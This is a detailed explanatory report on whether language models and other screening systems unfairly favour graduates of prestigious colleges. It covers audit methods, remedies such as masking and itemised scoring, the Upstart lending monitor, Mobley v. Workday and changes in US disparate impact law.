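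Testing a language model this way takes hours instead of years. A researcher can submit the Columbia and Stony Brook résumés on their own, then add the same skills test result to both, and then the same work sample. If Columbia's lead falls from 0.30 points to 0.05, the model was probably using the name as a substitute for missing evidence. If the lead stays at 0.30, the model is more likely giving a fixed bonus for a famous name. MIT's lead narrows among candidates with an article in *Nature*, which may be an example of the first pattern.

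A premium that fades may still come from a false belief. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) separates two effects of better information on a group's average pay. Better information helps employers match workers to tasks, which never lowers the average. It also makes employers' earlier beliefs matter less, which raises pay for a group they had underrated and lowers it for one they had overrated.

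Phelps's formula shows why the test can't detect such an error. Suppose graduates of two colleges differ by two points on average, but the model acts as if they differed by ten. Raising the reliability of the individual evidence from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the model's gap from five points to one. If the model used the correct difference, the gap would shrink from one point to 0.2. Both gaps fall by 80%, so only a comparison with real performance would reveal the mistake.

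A premium that doesn't fade is ambiguous too. Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo (2010), in *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital*, found evidence that attending college directly reveals key aspects of workers' ability to employers. If employers learn most of what they need to know from the degree, the premium can persist even if it is purely a response to ability.

### Comparing scores with later performance

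The most direct check is whether the premium matches a real difference in how people do the job:

excess premium = points the model adds for the college − points that the performance difference justifies

It is easier to compare employees who had the same model score when they applied. Suppose analysts who scored 75 later get average performance ratings of 3.4 out of 5 if they went to Columbia and 3.6 if they went to Stony Brook. The model would have given Columbia too much credit, because the Stony Brook graduates had to be better to reach the same score. Equal ratings would suggest that the credit for Columbia was about right.

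An employer would need to repeat this for each model, because the same score can mean different things from different models. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, the score that best matched a model's decision to shortlist ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

Few employers have enough data for such a comparison. Detecting a performance difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 1,600 employees from each group of colleges, and detecting a difference of 0.2 still takes about 400. Managers' ratings may also favour graduates of well-known colleges, in which case the comparison would make the same bias in the model look like accurate prediction.

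A deeper problem is that employers see only the performance of people they selected. If a firm has never interviewed anyone from Stony Brook, its records can't show that it was wrong. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that inconsistent decisions can rescue the data. In his model, a recruiter with a taste for one type of candidate chooses the other type only when:

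random impulse > taste − reward × difference in pass rates

Suppose the recruiter's taste for famous colleges is worth 2, the reward for finding someone who passes the interview is 10, and candidates from less famous colleges are ten percentage points more likely to pass. The recruiter then needs a random impulse above 1 in favour of one of these candidates to choose them. If impulses have a standard deviation of 1, this happens about 16% of the time, often enough for an algorithm to learn that these candidates do well. If the standard deviation is 0.25, it happens about three times in 100,000, and an algorithm would learn to copy the recruiter.

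Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a screening algorithm at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained the algorithm on its past interview results, then let it override human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both the algorithm and the humans. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

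The gains came largely from less traditional candidates, including graduates of non-elite colleges and people without referrals or experience. This suggests that the human screeners had put too much weight on conventional credentials, although it doesn't show how much weight they gave to college in particular. The algorithm had learned from this company's own interviews, unlike a general-purpose language model, which has associations from its training text.

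Cowgill also found that an algorithm's weights can be misleading about which candidates it helps. An algorithm may score inexperienced candidates lower and still lead to more of them being hired, because the human screeners it replaced marked them down further. In the same way, a language model that scores Columbia graduates slightly higher could increase the number of Stony Brook graduates who get interviews. A substitution audit measures the difference in scores, but measuring the model's effect on hiring requires comparing it with the employer's previous method.

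Career outcomes are easier to collect than performance data, but they are less suitable for judging college tier. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score interviews for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive of employment and seniority as the recruiters' scores or résumé measures.

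That is good evidence that the tool detected something recruiters had missed in interviews. But getting hired and promoted depends partly on what other employers prefer. If those employers favour graduates of famous colleges, a screening model that does the same will predict careers well, even if those graduates are no better at the work.

### Whether an accurate predictor can be unfair

A model could pass all of these tests, giving a college credit that exactly matches the real difference in performance, and still produce very unequal results. Suppose 100 applicants come from rich families and 100 from poor ones, all equally able at 18. Thirty of the rich and ten of the poor attend an elite college, whose teaching raises their chance of doing the job well from 50% to 60%. An employer who interviews only the elite graduates is using an accurate predictor, but 75% of the people interviewed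 come from rich families.

One view is that the employer has done nothing wrong, because it didn't cause the unequal access to college and the graduates are better prepared. If it ignored the college, it would pass over some people who would have done better work, including the ten from poor families who got in. The business necessity defence in American law is a related idea.

Employers also have little incentive to ask why a college predicts performance. The economics blog post *Educational Signaling and Statistical Discrimination*, from Bet On It, points out that a stereotype about Harvard graduates is useful to an employer whether Harvard taught them skills or merely admitted capable people. This explains why employers rely on college names but doesn't justify the practice.

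The opposing view is that accuracy doesn't make the practice fair, because it still penalizes applicants for an inequality they didn't create. The accuracy may also be partly circular, since later success can't justify a hiring preference if the preference helped produce it. AEI's *Employers should drop hiring preferences for elite 34 colleges*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, cites a study of 26,000 prominent people, such as chief executives and members of Congress, more than half of whom had attended one of 34 elite colleges. The piece attributes this partly to the coveted first jobs that those colleges help their graduates get.

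The charge of circularity is convincing when success means salary or seniority, but much less so when it means measured performance at work. In the example, the elite graduates do perform better, so only the moral objection applies. The strength of that objection should depend on what else the employer could use to judge applicants. If there is no other evidence, ignoring the college would make hiring somewhat worse. If a short spreadsheet exercise predicts an analyst's work at least as well, the college adds little, and relying on it excludes most of the suitable applicants. Of the 104 applicants in the example who would do the job well, 80 did not attend the elite college, and 45 of those 80 come from poor families.

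## Hiding the college name and other remedies

An employer who distrusts a model's response to college names can hide the names, collect better evidence, change the model's instructions, add context about each applicant, or have people check the results. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on race or gender, but few on colleges.

### Masking the name

A program would mask the college on the analyst's résumé by replacing "Stony Brook University" with a phrase such as "a university" before the model reads the file. The degree, subject, grades and dates would stay. Applicants who differed only in the college named would then look identical, so a substitution audit would find no gap. The program would also have to mask the university email address, the campus newspaper and any scholarship named after the college. A milder version replaces the name with a broad group of similar colleges,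 as one lender has done in a loan model.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on job applications. It audits a tool that suggests the order in which hiring committees on a Dutch academic jobs platform should read CVs. The tool removes names and contact details but keeps institutions because its designers consider them relevant. On 300 invented CVs, masking the institutions changed scores by an average of 0.96 points out of 100, compared with 0.49 for changing the phone number. Masking moved two CVs into or out of the top 75 and did not change how far down the list the committee would have had to read to find 95% of the suitable candidates.

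Masking made little difference, but the institutions were fictional, so the tool couldn't have learned a reputation for any of them. The tool also uses a small text-matching model, which may respond to names less than a large language model does. The peer-review experiment by Howell and colleagues used real universities, and hiding the author there may mostly have removed a bonus for Harvard and Stanford.

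Simple filters can miss many identifying details. *HexEval* (2026), a system for assessing scholars, removes such details from their papers before a model reads them. In a sample of 100 papers, 53% contained explicit clues such as names or affiliations before cleaning, and 52% still did after a rule-based filter. After a language model cleaned the text, an automatic check found none. Cleaning applications with a second model adds cost, however, and could accidentally alter an applicant's record.

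### The Singapore study of anonymised résumés

Hiding one detail on a résumé doesn't help much if other details give the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this for ethnicity and gender in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write one nameless résumé for each job. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with men or women from four ethnic groups. Each job had 41 résumés, five for each of the eight groups and one with no additions, for a total of 4,100. The table shows one version for each of four groups.

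| Group | Languages | Activity | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | English, Mandarin | Robotics club | Repairing electronics | Building computers |
| Malay women | English, Malay | Malay dance | Teaching dance to children | Performing at weddings |
| Indian men | English, Tamil | Cricket team | Coaching underprivileged young people | Cricket, gaming, the gym |
| White women | English, Dutch, French | Dressage | Helping disabled riders | Horse riding, Pilates |

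The 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others. The models compared each résumé version with the one that had no added section, in both orders and with ties allowed. Separately, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100.

The models could easily identify the ethnicity and gender a résumé suggested. Tan and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, the languages alone gave about 0.97 for ethnicity, and removing everything lowered it to 0.13. Its F1 for gender was only 0.47 with languages alone, but rose to 0.77 when activities were added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. When 32 human volunteers saw all four types of detail, they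 did about as well as the models.

The details also affected the results. In the direct comparisons, the average gap between the best and worst groups was 6.5 percentage points. In the scoring test, the average gap in how often groups got the top score for a job was 6.3 points. Chinese men usually did best, and the Indian and Malay groups tended to do worst. Asking for a short explanation raised both averages to 7.2 points, although the effect varied between models. Telling four of the models to score identical candidates identically reduced their average gap only slightly, from 6.7 points to 6.1.

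Some of these details could suggest useful skills, since a robotics club may be relevant to an engineering job. Tan and colleagues therefore tested four models with only the languages changed. The Chinese version did best in all four, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points.

The size of the preference is less clear. The scoring measure treats a résumé one point below the best the same as one 20 points below, so it can make tiny differences look large. The models also tended to favour résumés with the added section, whichever group it suggested, so the direct comparisons partly measured a preference for fuller résumés.

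For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. All listed English as the only language, but the descriptions of community work and interests varied to suggest different ethnic groups. Nine open models identified the intended group 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint. Yet any general difference in score between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

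Together, the two studies give strong evidence that anonymised résumés still reveal an applicant's group, but much weaker evidence that this changes many decisions. Neither tested the effect of college names. The Singapore résumés kept the applicant's college, but it was the same in every version of a résumé.

### Clues to college tier that would remain

Some of the Singapore details also suggest class. The White versions included dressage and a sailing club, while one Malay version mentioned caring for younger siblings. A masked American résumé could contain similar clues. Rowing and squash clubs are more common at selective private colleges, and a summer job in a small town in upstate New York makes some colleges more likely than others. In India, an entrance rank can reveal more than the college name.

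Internships may be the strongest clue to a hidden college name, because some prestigious employers recruit mainly at certain campuses. An internship may also add prestige of its own. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, the name of a famous journal raised scores far more than the name of a famous university. A well-known bank on an analyst's résumé might have a similar effect.

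As with the clues to caste on an Indian résumé, several weak clues can add up. Suppose 20% of applicants went to a top-tier college, and that an internship at a famous bank is four times as common among them as among other applicants, and membership of a squash club three times as common. If the two clues are independent, then:

odds of a top-tier college = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 4 × 3 = 3

An applicant with both clues would have a 75% chance of having attended a top-tier college, even with the name hidden, or somewhat less if the clues overlap.

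Writing style is harder to remove. Keita and colleagues found that replacing stereotypically feminine descriptions with masculine ones raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested, even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and Li, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. In its simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If students at some colleges are more likely to use that model, masking the college would not remove their advantage.

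No published study appears to have masked college names on résumés and then asked models to guess the tier. An employer could run this test on its own applicants' résumés before relying on masking. If the model guessed well, the employer would then need to check whether scores still differed by tier among applicants with similar qualifications.

### Work samples and itemised scoring

Giving the model something more informative may be a better way to reduce the weight of a college name. For the analyst job, every applicant could complete the same short spreadsheet exercise. Under Phelps's formula, a careful screener would then rely less on the college.

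Some evidence suggests that extra information improves selection. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which employers chose finalists either from résumés or with information from AI interviews. The finalists chosen with interview information passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. This large gain doesn't show whether an applicant's college mattered less. Tests also take applicants' time, and people who can afford coaching may do better on them.

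Basu and Chakraborty used itemised scoring, in which a model records facts in fixed categories and a simple program makes the decision. In their lending version, the program gives two points for good credit and one each for stable employment and low debt, and approves anyone with at least two points. A college name has no effect unless it changes what the model records.

This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on college names, and it worked in hiring but not in college admission. Results also varied by model. Across all ten fields and all types of cue, the share of decisions that changed fell from 5.3% to 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, perhaps because that model recorded the facts inconsistently. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 6.0% to 1.7%, and then to 1.3% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to fix some of the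 remaining errors.

Fixed rules work badly for unusual careers, and someone has to write a separate set for each kind of job. The method seems best suited to jobs with clear requirements that fit precise categories.

### Telling the model to ignore prestige

Instructing the model is the easiest remedy to apply, but the evidence for it is weak. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 questions. They then swapped the marks of prestige between high- and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. These marks included the authors' citation records and universities, the place of publication and the paper's citation count.

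| Instruction | Recommendations that changed | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None about prestige | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Do not consider fame, institution or citations | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The stronger instruction helped all eight models. The milder one seemed to backfire in the three most advanced (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), where the share of changed recommendations rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points. That increase is significant for the three together but not for any one of them. Both instructions reduced mentions of prestige much more than they reduced changes in the recommendations, so an employer who read only the explanations would overestimate the improvement.

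Some of the changes were probably random, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness. The study is also a poor guide to the effect of college names, because in a pilot with three small models, an author's university had almost no influence once the researchers accounted for the other marks of prestige. The place of publication had the most influence.

Results for race and gender are not much more encouraging. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, instructions against bias did not prevent racial gaps. Their alternative is to edit the model's internals, which most employers cannot do. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which minor changes to a prompt reversed the direction of a bias. An employer can reasonably try a strong instruction, but should run the same audit with and without it.

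### Adding context about the applicant

Masking gives the model less information about an applicant's background, whereas contextual information gives it more. The application might state that the applicant was the first in the family to attend college, received a Pell Grant or went to a high school with few advanced courses. The aim is to compare achievements with opportunities:

contextual result = applicant's result − average result of people with similar opportunities

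An applicant who scores 1,300 on a test at a school that averages 1,000 is 300 points above that average, while one who scores 1,400 at a school that averages 1,350 is only 50 points above. The second applicant may still be better prepared today, so the gap between an applicant's score and the school's average is more useful for judging potential than current skill.

Language models respond to such context, but by very different amounts, as Nghiem and colleagues found for first-generation status in their American admissions experiment. If an employer simply added this fact to the file, its weight would depend on the model, so a fixed adjustment would be more predictable.

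Context can also lower expectations, as it did when models advised students described as low-income. Applicants may not want to disclose hardship, and employers would need a way to verify it. None of the experiments described here tested whether context offsets a penalty for a less prestigious college on a job application.

### Human reviewers

Many employers rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review.

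Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works for race. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status jobs with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity groups to present candidates as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The participants completed 1,526 scenarios in which the AI's racial preferences varied.

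Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favoured one group, they favoured the same group. When the bias was severe, they chose the candidates the AI favoured about 90% of the time, so their review corrected very little of the bias.

Participants probably found the recommendations easier to accept because the candidates were similar in quality, so they gave up little by following them. Reviewers might resist more if the AI recommended someone clearly unqualified. But a small preference for a college would matter most when candidates are closely matched. Two of the researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the process are therefore not enough.

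Human review may be an even weaker safeguard against bias by college tier. The participants showed no overall racial preference when they worked alone, but in Gaddis's experiment, real employers responded much more often to graduates of Harvard, Stanford and Duke. Reviewers who favour famous colleges themselves have no reason to object when a model's ratings do the same.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that tests of unconscious associations could be useful in hiring training. Another option is to use the model only to suggest a reading order, as the Dutch tool does, and have people read every application. This prevents automatic rejections but saves less time, and the order could still influence the readers.

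### Who gains and who loses from masking

Hiding the college name also removes useful information, which hurts some applicants from poor families. For a Columbia student from a poor family, the college name may be the best evidence of ability on the résumé, because internships often depend on money or connections.

The earlier example of 100 rich and 100 poor applicants shows who is affected. Thirty of the rich applicants and ten of the poor ones attended an elite college. Sixty percent of the elite-college graduates would do the job well, compared with 50% of the other applicants. The employer can interview about 40 people.

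Suppose that, once the names are hidden, the employer looks for a prestigious internship, and that getting one doesn't depend on ability. Among elite graduates, 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor have one. Among other graduates, 20% of the rich and about 7% of the poor do. Alternatively, the employer could set a work sample test passed by 30% of applicants who would do the job well and 10% of those who wouldn't. The table shows how many people from each group would get an interview, rounded to the nearest whole number.

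| How the employer chooses | Rich, elite college | Poor, elite college | Rich, other college | Poor, other college | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College name | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Name hidden, internship decides | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Name hidden, work sample decides | 7 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 31 |

If the college name is masked and internships are used instead, the number of poor applicants interviewed falls from ten to eight, and slightly fewer of those interviewed would do the job well. If a work sample is used instead, the number of poor applicants interviewed rises to 20 and the quality of the group improves. In both cases, interviews for poor graduates of the elite college fall from ten to two, so the objection holds for them. Adding context to their applications might help, though this is untested.

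The example exaggerates the effect of masking by assuming that the employer first interviewed only elite graduates. In the experiments described earlier, the models mostly changed scores by a few tenths of a point or less, so masking would usually help or hurt far fewer people than it does in the example.

How much information an employer loses by hiding the college name also depends on what replaces it. Among those who pass the work sample, 82% of elite graduates and 75% of the others would do the job well, so the college name still has some predictive value. But if the employer could interview only 20 of the 41 people who passed, giving elite graduates priority would yield an average of 15.6 who would do the job well, compared with 15.3 if it chose at random.

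## The law on screening by college

American law lets an employer prefer graduates of certain colleges. The preference becomes a legal problem mainly when it also disadvantages a group the law protects, such as a racial group. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that has this effect can be unlawful if the job doesn't justify the rule, even if the employer didn't intend the effect.

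### Disparate impact step by step

The doctrine began with an educational requirement. Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black workers at one North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for a transfer to better jobs, and added two aptitude tests in 1965, when the new federal ban on job discrimination took effect. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well. The Court ruled against Duke Power because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to performance in those jobs.

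Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

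For the first step, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, uses the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Suppose a model screens 200 white and 100 Black applicants for the analyst job, and passes 60 of the white applicants (30%) and 18 of the Black ones (18%). The ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6. The overall pass rate is 26%, so the significance test gives:

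z = (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ √[0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/100)] = 2.2

The z-score is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the model fails both tests. With half as many applicants and the same pass rates, z would be 1.6, and the employer could argue that the gap might be due to chance.

A strict college filter could easily fail the four-fifths rule. If 20% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants attended the colleges on an employer's list, the impact ratio would be 0.5. The small score differences found in most experiments on language models would rarely cause a failure. Suppose a model lowers the scores of graduates of less prestigious colleges by 0.08 standard deviations, and these graduates make up 90% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. The average gap between the two groups is then 0.008 standard deviations. If the employer interviews the top 10%, the impact ratio is about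 0.99.

The second step depends on how well an applicant's college predicts job performance. Duke Power argued that its requirements would generally improve the quality of its workforce, but the Court found that insufficient. An employer who favours Columbia over Stony Brook when hiring analysts would similarly need evidence that the college predicts performance as an analyst, and few employers have it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) criticises the business necessity defence because it can let an employer keep a procedure that shuts many people out.

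At the third step, the applicant could propose a work sample such as the spreadsheet exercise. If it predicted performance as well as the college name and produced a smaller racial gap, the employer would have trouble defending the college preference.

### Why low income is usually no basis for a claim

Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws add age and disability. None of them covers low income or parents' education. If the Stony Brook graduate is white and poor, and is rejected by a model because of the college, they usually have no discrimination claim. A Black applicant rejected for the same reason might have one if screening by college also lowered the pass rate of Black applicants as a group.

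Credit law comes slightly closer to covering class because it prohibits discrimination against people for receiving public assistance, but not for having had poor parents.

A college could also count as a close proxy for race. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the law firm's first monitoring report on the lender, describes a close proxy as a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. It gives small geographic areas and preferred language as examples. Using a close proxy can count as intentional discrimination, for which business necessity is no defence. A variable that marked colleges as historically Black would be at high risk of being treated as a close proxy. A general ranking of colleges would be harder to challenge this way, since it also carries information about ability.

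The law protects white applicants too, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A preference for HBCUs, like the one Karvonen and Marks found, could therefore also cause an employer legal trouble.

### How Upstart priced loans by college

The best-documented deployed system that used college tier is a loan model run by Upstart, an American online lending platform. It was not a language model. It used more than 1,500 variables to predict whether borrowers would repay, and Upstart gave it the tier of each borrower's college as an input.

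For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for applicants who differed only in their college. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City who earned $50,000 and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. The table shows three of the five-year offers.

| College | Annual rate, including the fee | Initial fee | Total repaid |
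|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State (Hispanic-serving) | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard (historically Black) | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. Over three years, the difference was under $600.

Upstart replied that the Student Borrower Protection Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report, and that both the report and the model had changed in that time. It attributed about half of the price differences to those changes, which would still leave about half. It also said that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the 26. The Center disputed that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that time. It could have settled much of this disagreement by repeating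 the New York University request on the same day as each of the other requests.

The same publication has weaker evidence about community colleges. It compared two Wells Fargo student loans, one for four-year colleges and one for community colleges and career training. At the average of the advertised rates, a $10,000 loan cost the community college borrower $1,134 more. At the highest advertised rates, the community college loan was slightly cheaper overall because it had a shorter term. The comparison shows that the bank sorted borrowers by type of college, but not what any particular student would have paid.

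Upstart told senators that its model sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admission test score of their entrants, according to the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a 2020 review by Democratic committee members. The model did not use each college's name directly. The bottom group had 999 colleges and the top group had seven. Relman Colfax reports that over 95% of HBCUs were in the bottom half of the ranking.

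Upstart then stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority group. To do this, it compared each college with the average for its own type. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at these institutions and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

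This is a sensible correction for the average gap between the two types of college, but it solves only part of the problem. New Mexico State was about 59% Hispanic, so it would not meet the 80% threshold. The new grouping also does little about class, because the colleges whose graduates earn the most still tend to have richer students.

### The monitor and the less discriminatory model

In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax to monitor the model after these changes. In its second report (2021), Relman Colfax found that Upstart approved Black applicants substantially less often than white applicants. It set its threshold at a ratio of 0.9, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. It found no single variable that was a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out that the model had combined several variables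 into a proxy.

The monitor tested the whole model, so its reports do not show how much of the approval gap came from college. It also did not adjust the gap for legitimate differences in credit risk. The monitor treated the gap as a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative and did not conclude that Upstart had broken the law.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes two alternatives in detail. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model.

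| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models would have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.9. The monitor preferred Model 2 because its error fell within the range the monitor expected from the existing model, which extended ten points above that model's average. Model 2 also predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. Its extra error came from its other task, predicting who would repay early. Upstart updated its system before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the method for future models instead of adopting Model 2.

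The monitor and Upstart never agreed on that method. Suppose the existing model has an average error of 100 but could easily range from 90 to 110 in use. The monitor would accept an alternative with an error of 105 because it falls inside that range. Upstart wanted to run both models on the same data and measure the difference directly. If that difference were five points with a margin of error of one, the alternative would clearly be less accurate.

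Upstart's method is better for finding out which model predicts more accurately, but the monitor asked whether the loss of accuracy would matter in practice, which seems closer to the legal question. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Some information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the alternative, so this result is suggestive at best. A 3.6% fall in expected profit is also a real cost if the forecast is right.

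Relman Colfax's final report (2024) states that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but refused this one. Relman Colfax concedes that a court could side with Upstart, but warns that if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, companies will rarely have to adopt one, because developers have already tuned the existing model for accuracy. An employer choosing between a college ranking and a fairer screening model would face the same dispute.

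### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case on AI hiring tools, a reader could have guessed the plaintiff's race from his college. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has a finance degree from Morehouse College. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* reports that, according to his 2023 complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and his applications listed a degree from a historically Black college.

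In 2024, a federal court held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated part of their screening to it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead. In the passage quoted in *Can AI Discriminate?*, she relied on Mobley's "zero percent success rate" at the first screening stage and on the alleged bias in Workday's training data.

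In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court noted Mobley's Morehouse degree in its account of the facts but did not find that the degree caused any rejection. At that stage, it only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible. An audit that swapped Morehouse for a similar college that is not historically Black would provide much stronger evidence of whether the degree affected the outcome. The result might not help Mobley, since the language models in tests by Karvonen and Marks favoured Morehouse, though Workday's tools may work quite differently.

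In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the case on the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the central question for that group is whether the system disadvantages people over 40, so a ruling on it would not settle questions about college or race. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a later ruling let one plaintiff add allegations of discrimination by proxy to a disability claim, but dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim because she had not asked for permission to add it. The case was still going in mid-2026, and none of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated.

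### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines issued in 1978, so it may be withdrawn too. The EEOC has also voted to propose ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

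Applicants can still sue privately, because the executive order can't repeal the 1991 law. A lawyer quoted by CXM (2026) says that in cases such as Mobley's the theory is "alive and well". But applicants lose an agency with the power to demand an employer's data, which matters a great deal when nobody outside the company can see how a model scored them.

The change goes further in lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule removes much of the federal basis for the monitor's work at Upstart. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026)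 cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

States can still act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that disparate impact remains part of many state laws and of the federal Fair Housing Act. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement in which the state alleged that a lender's models had disadvantaged some racial groups by using the default rates of particular colleges.

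University admissions were already harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money.

### How pooled audits hide disparities

An audit's result can depend on which applications it groups together. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games designed by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models then either recommended them or did not. The models did not read résumés, so the study provides no evidence about college names. It is still the best evidence so far on how one vendor's screening works across many employers.

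Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately, as American guidelines intend. Of 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

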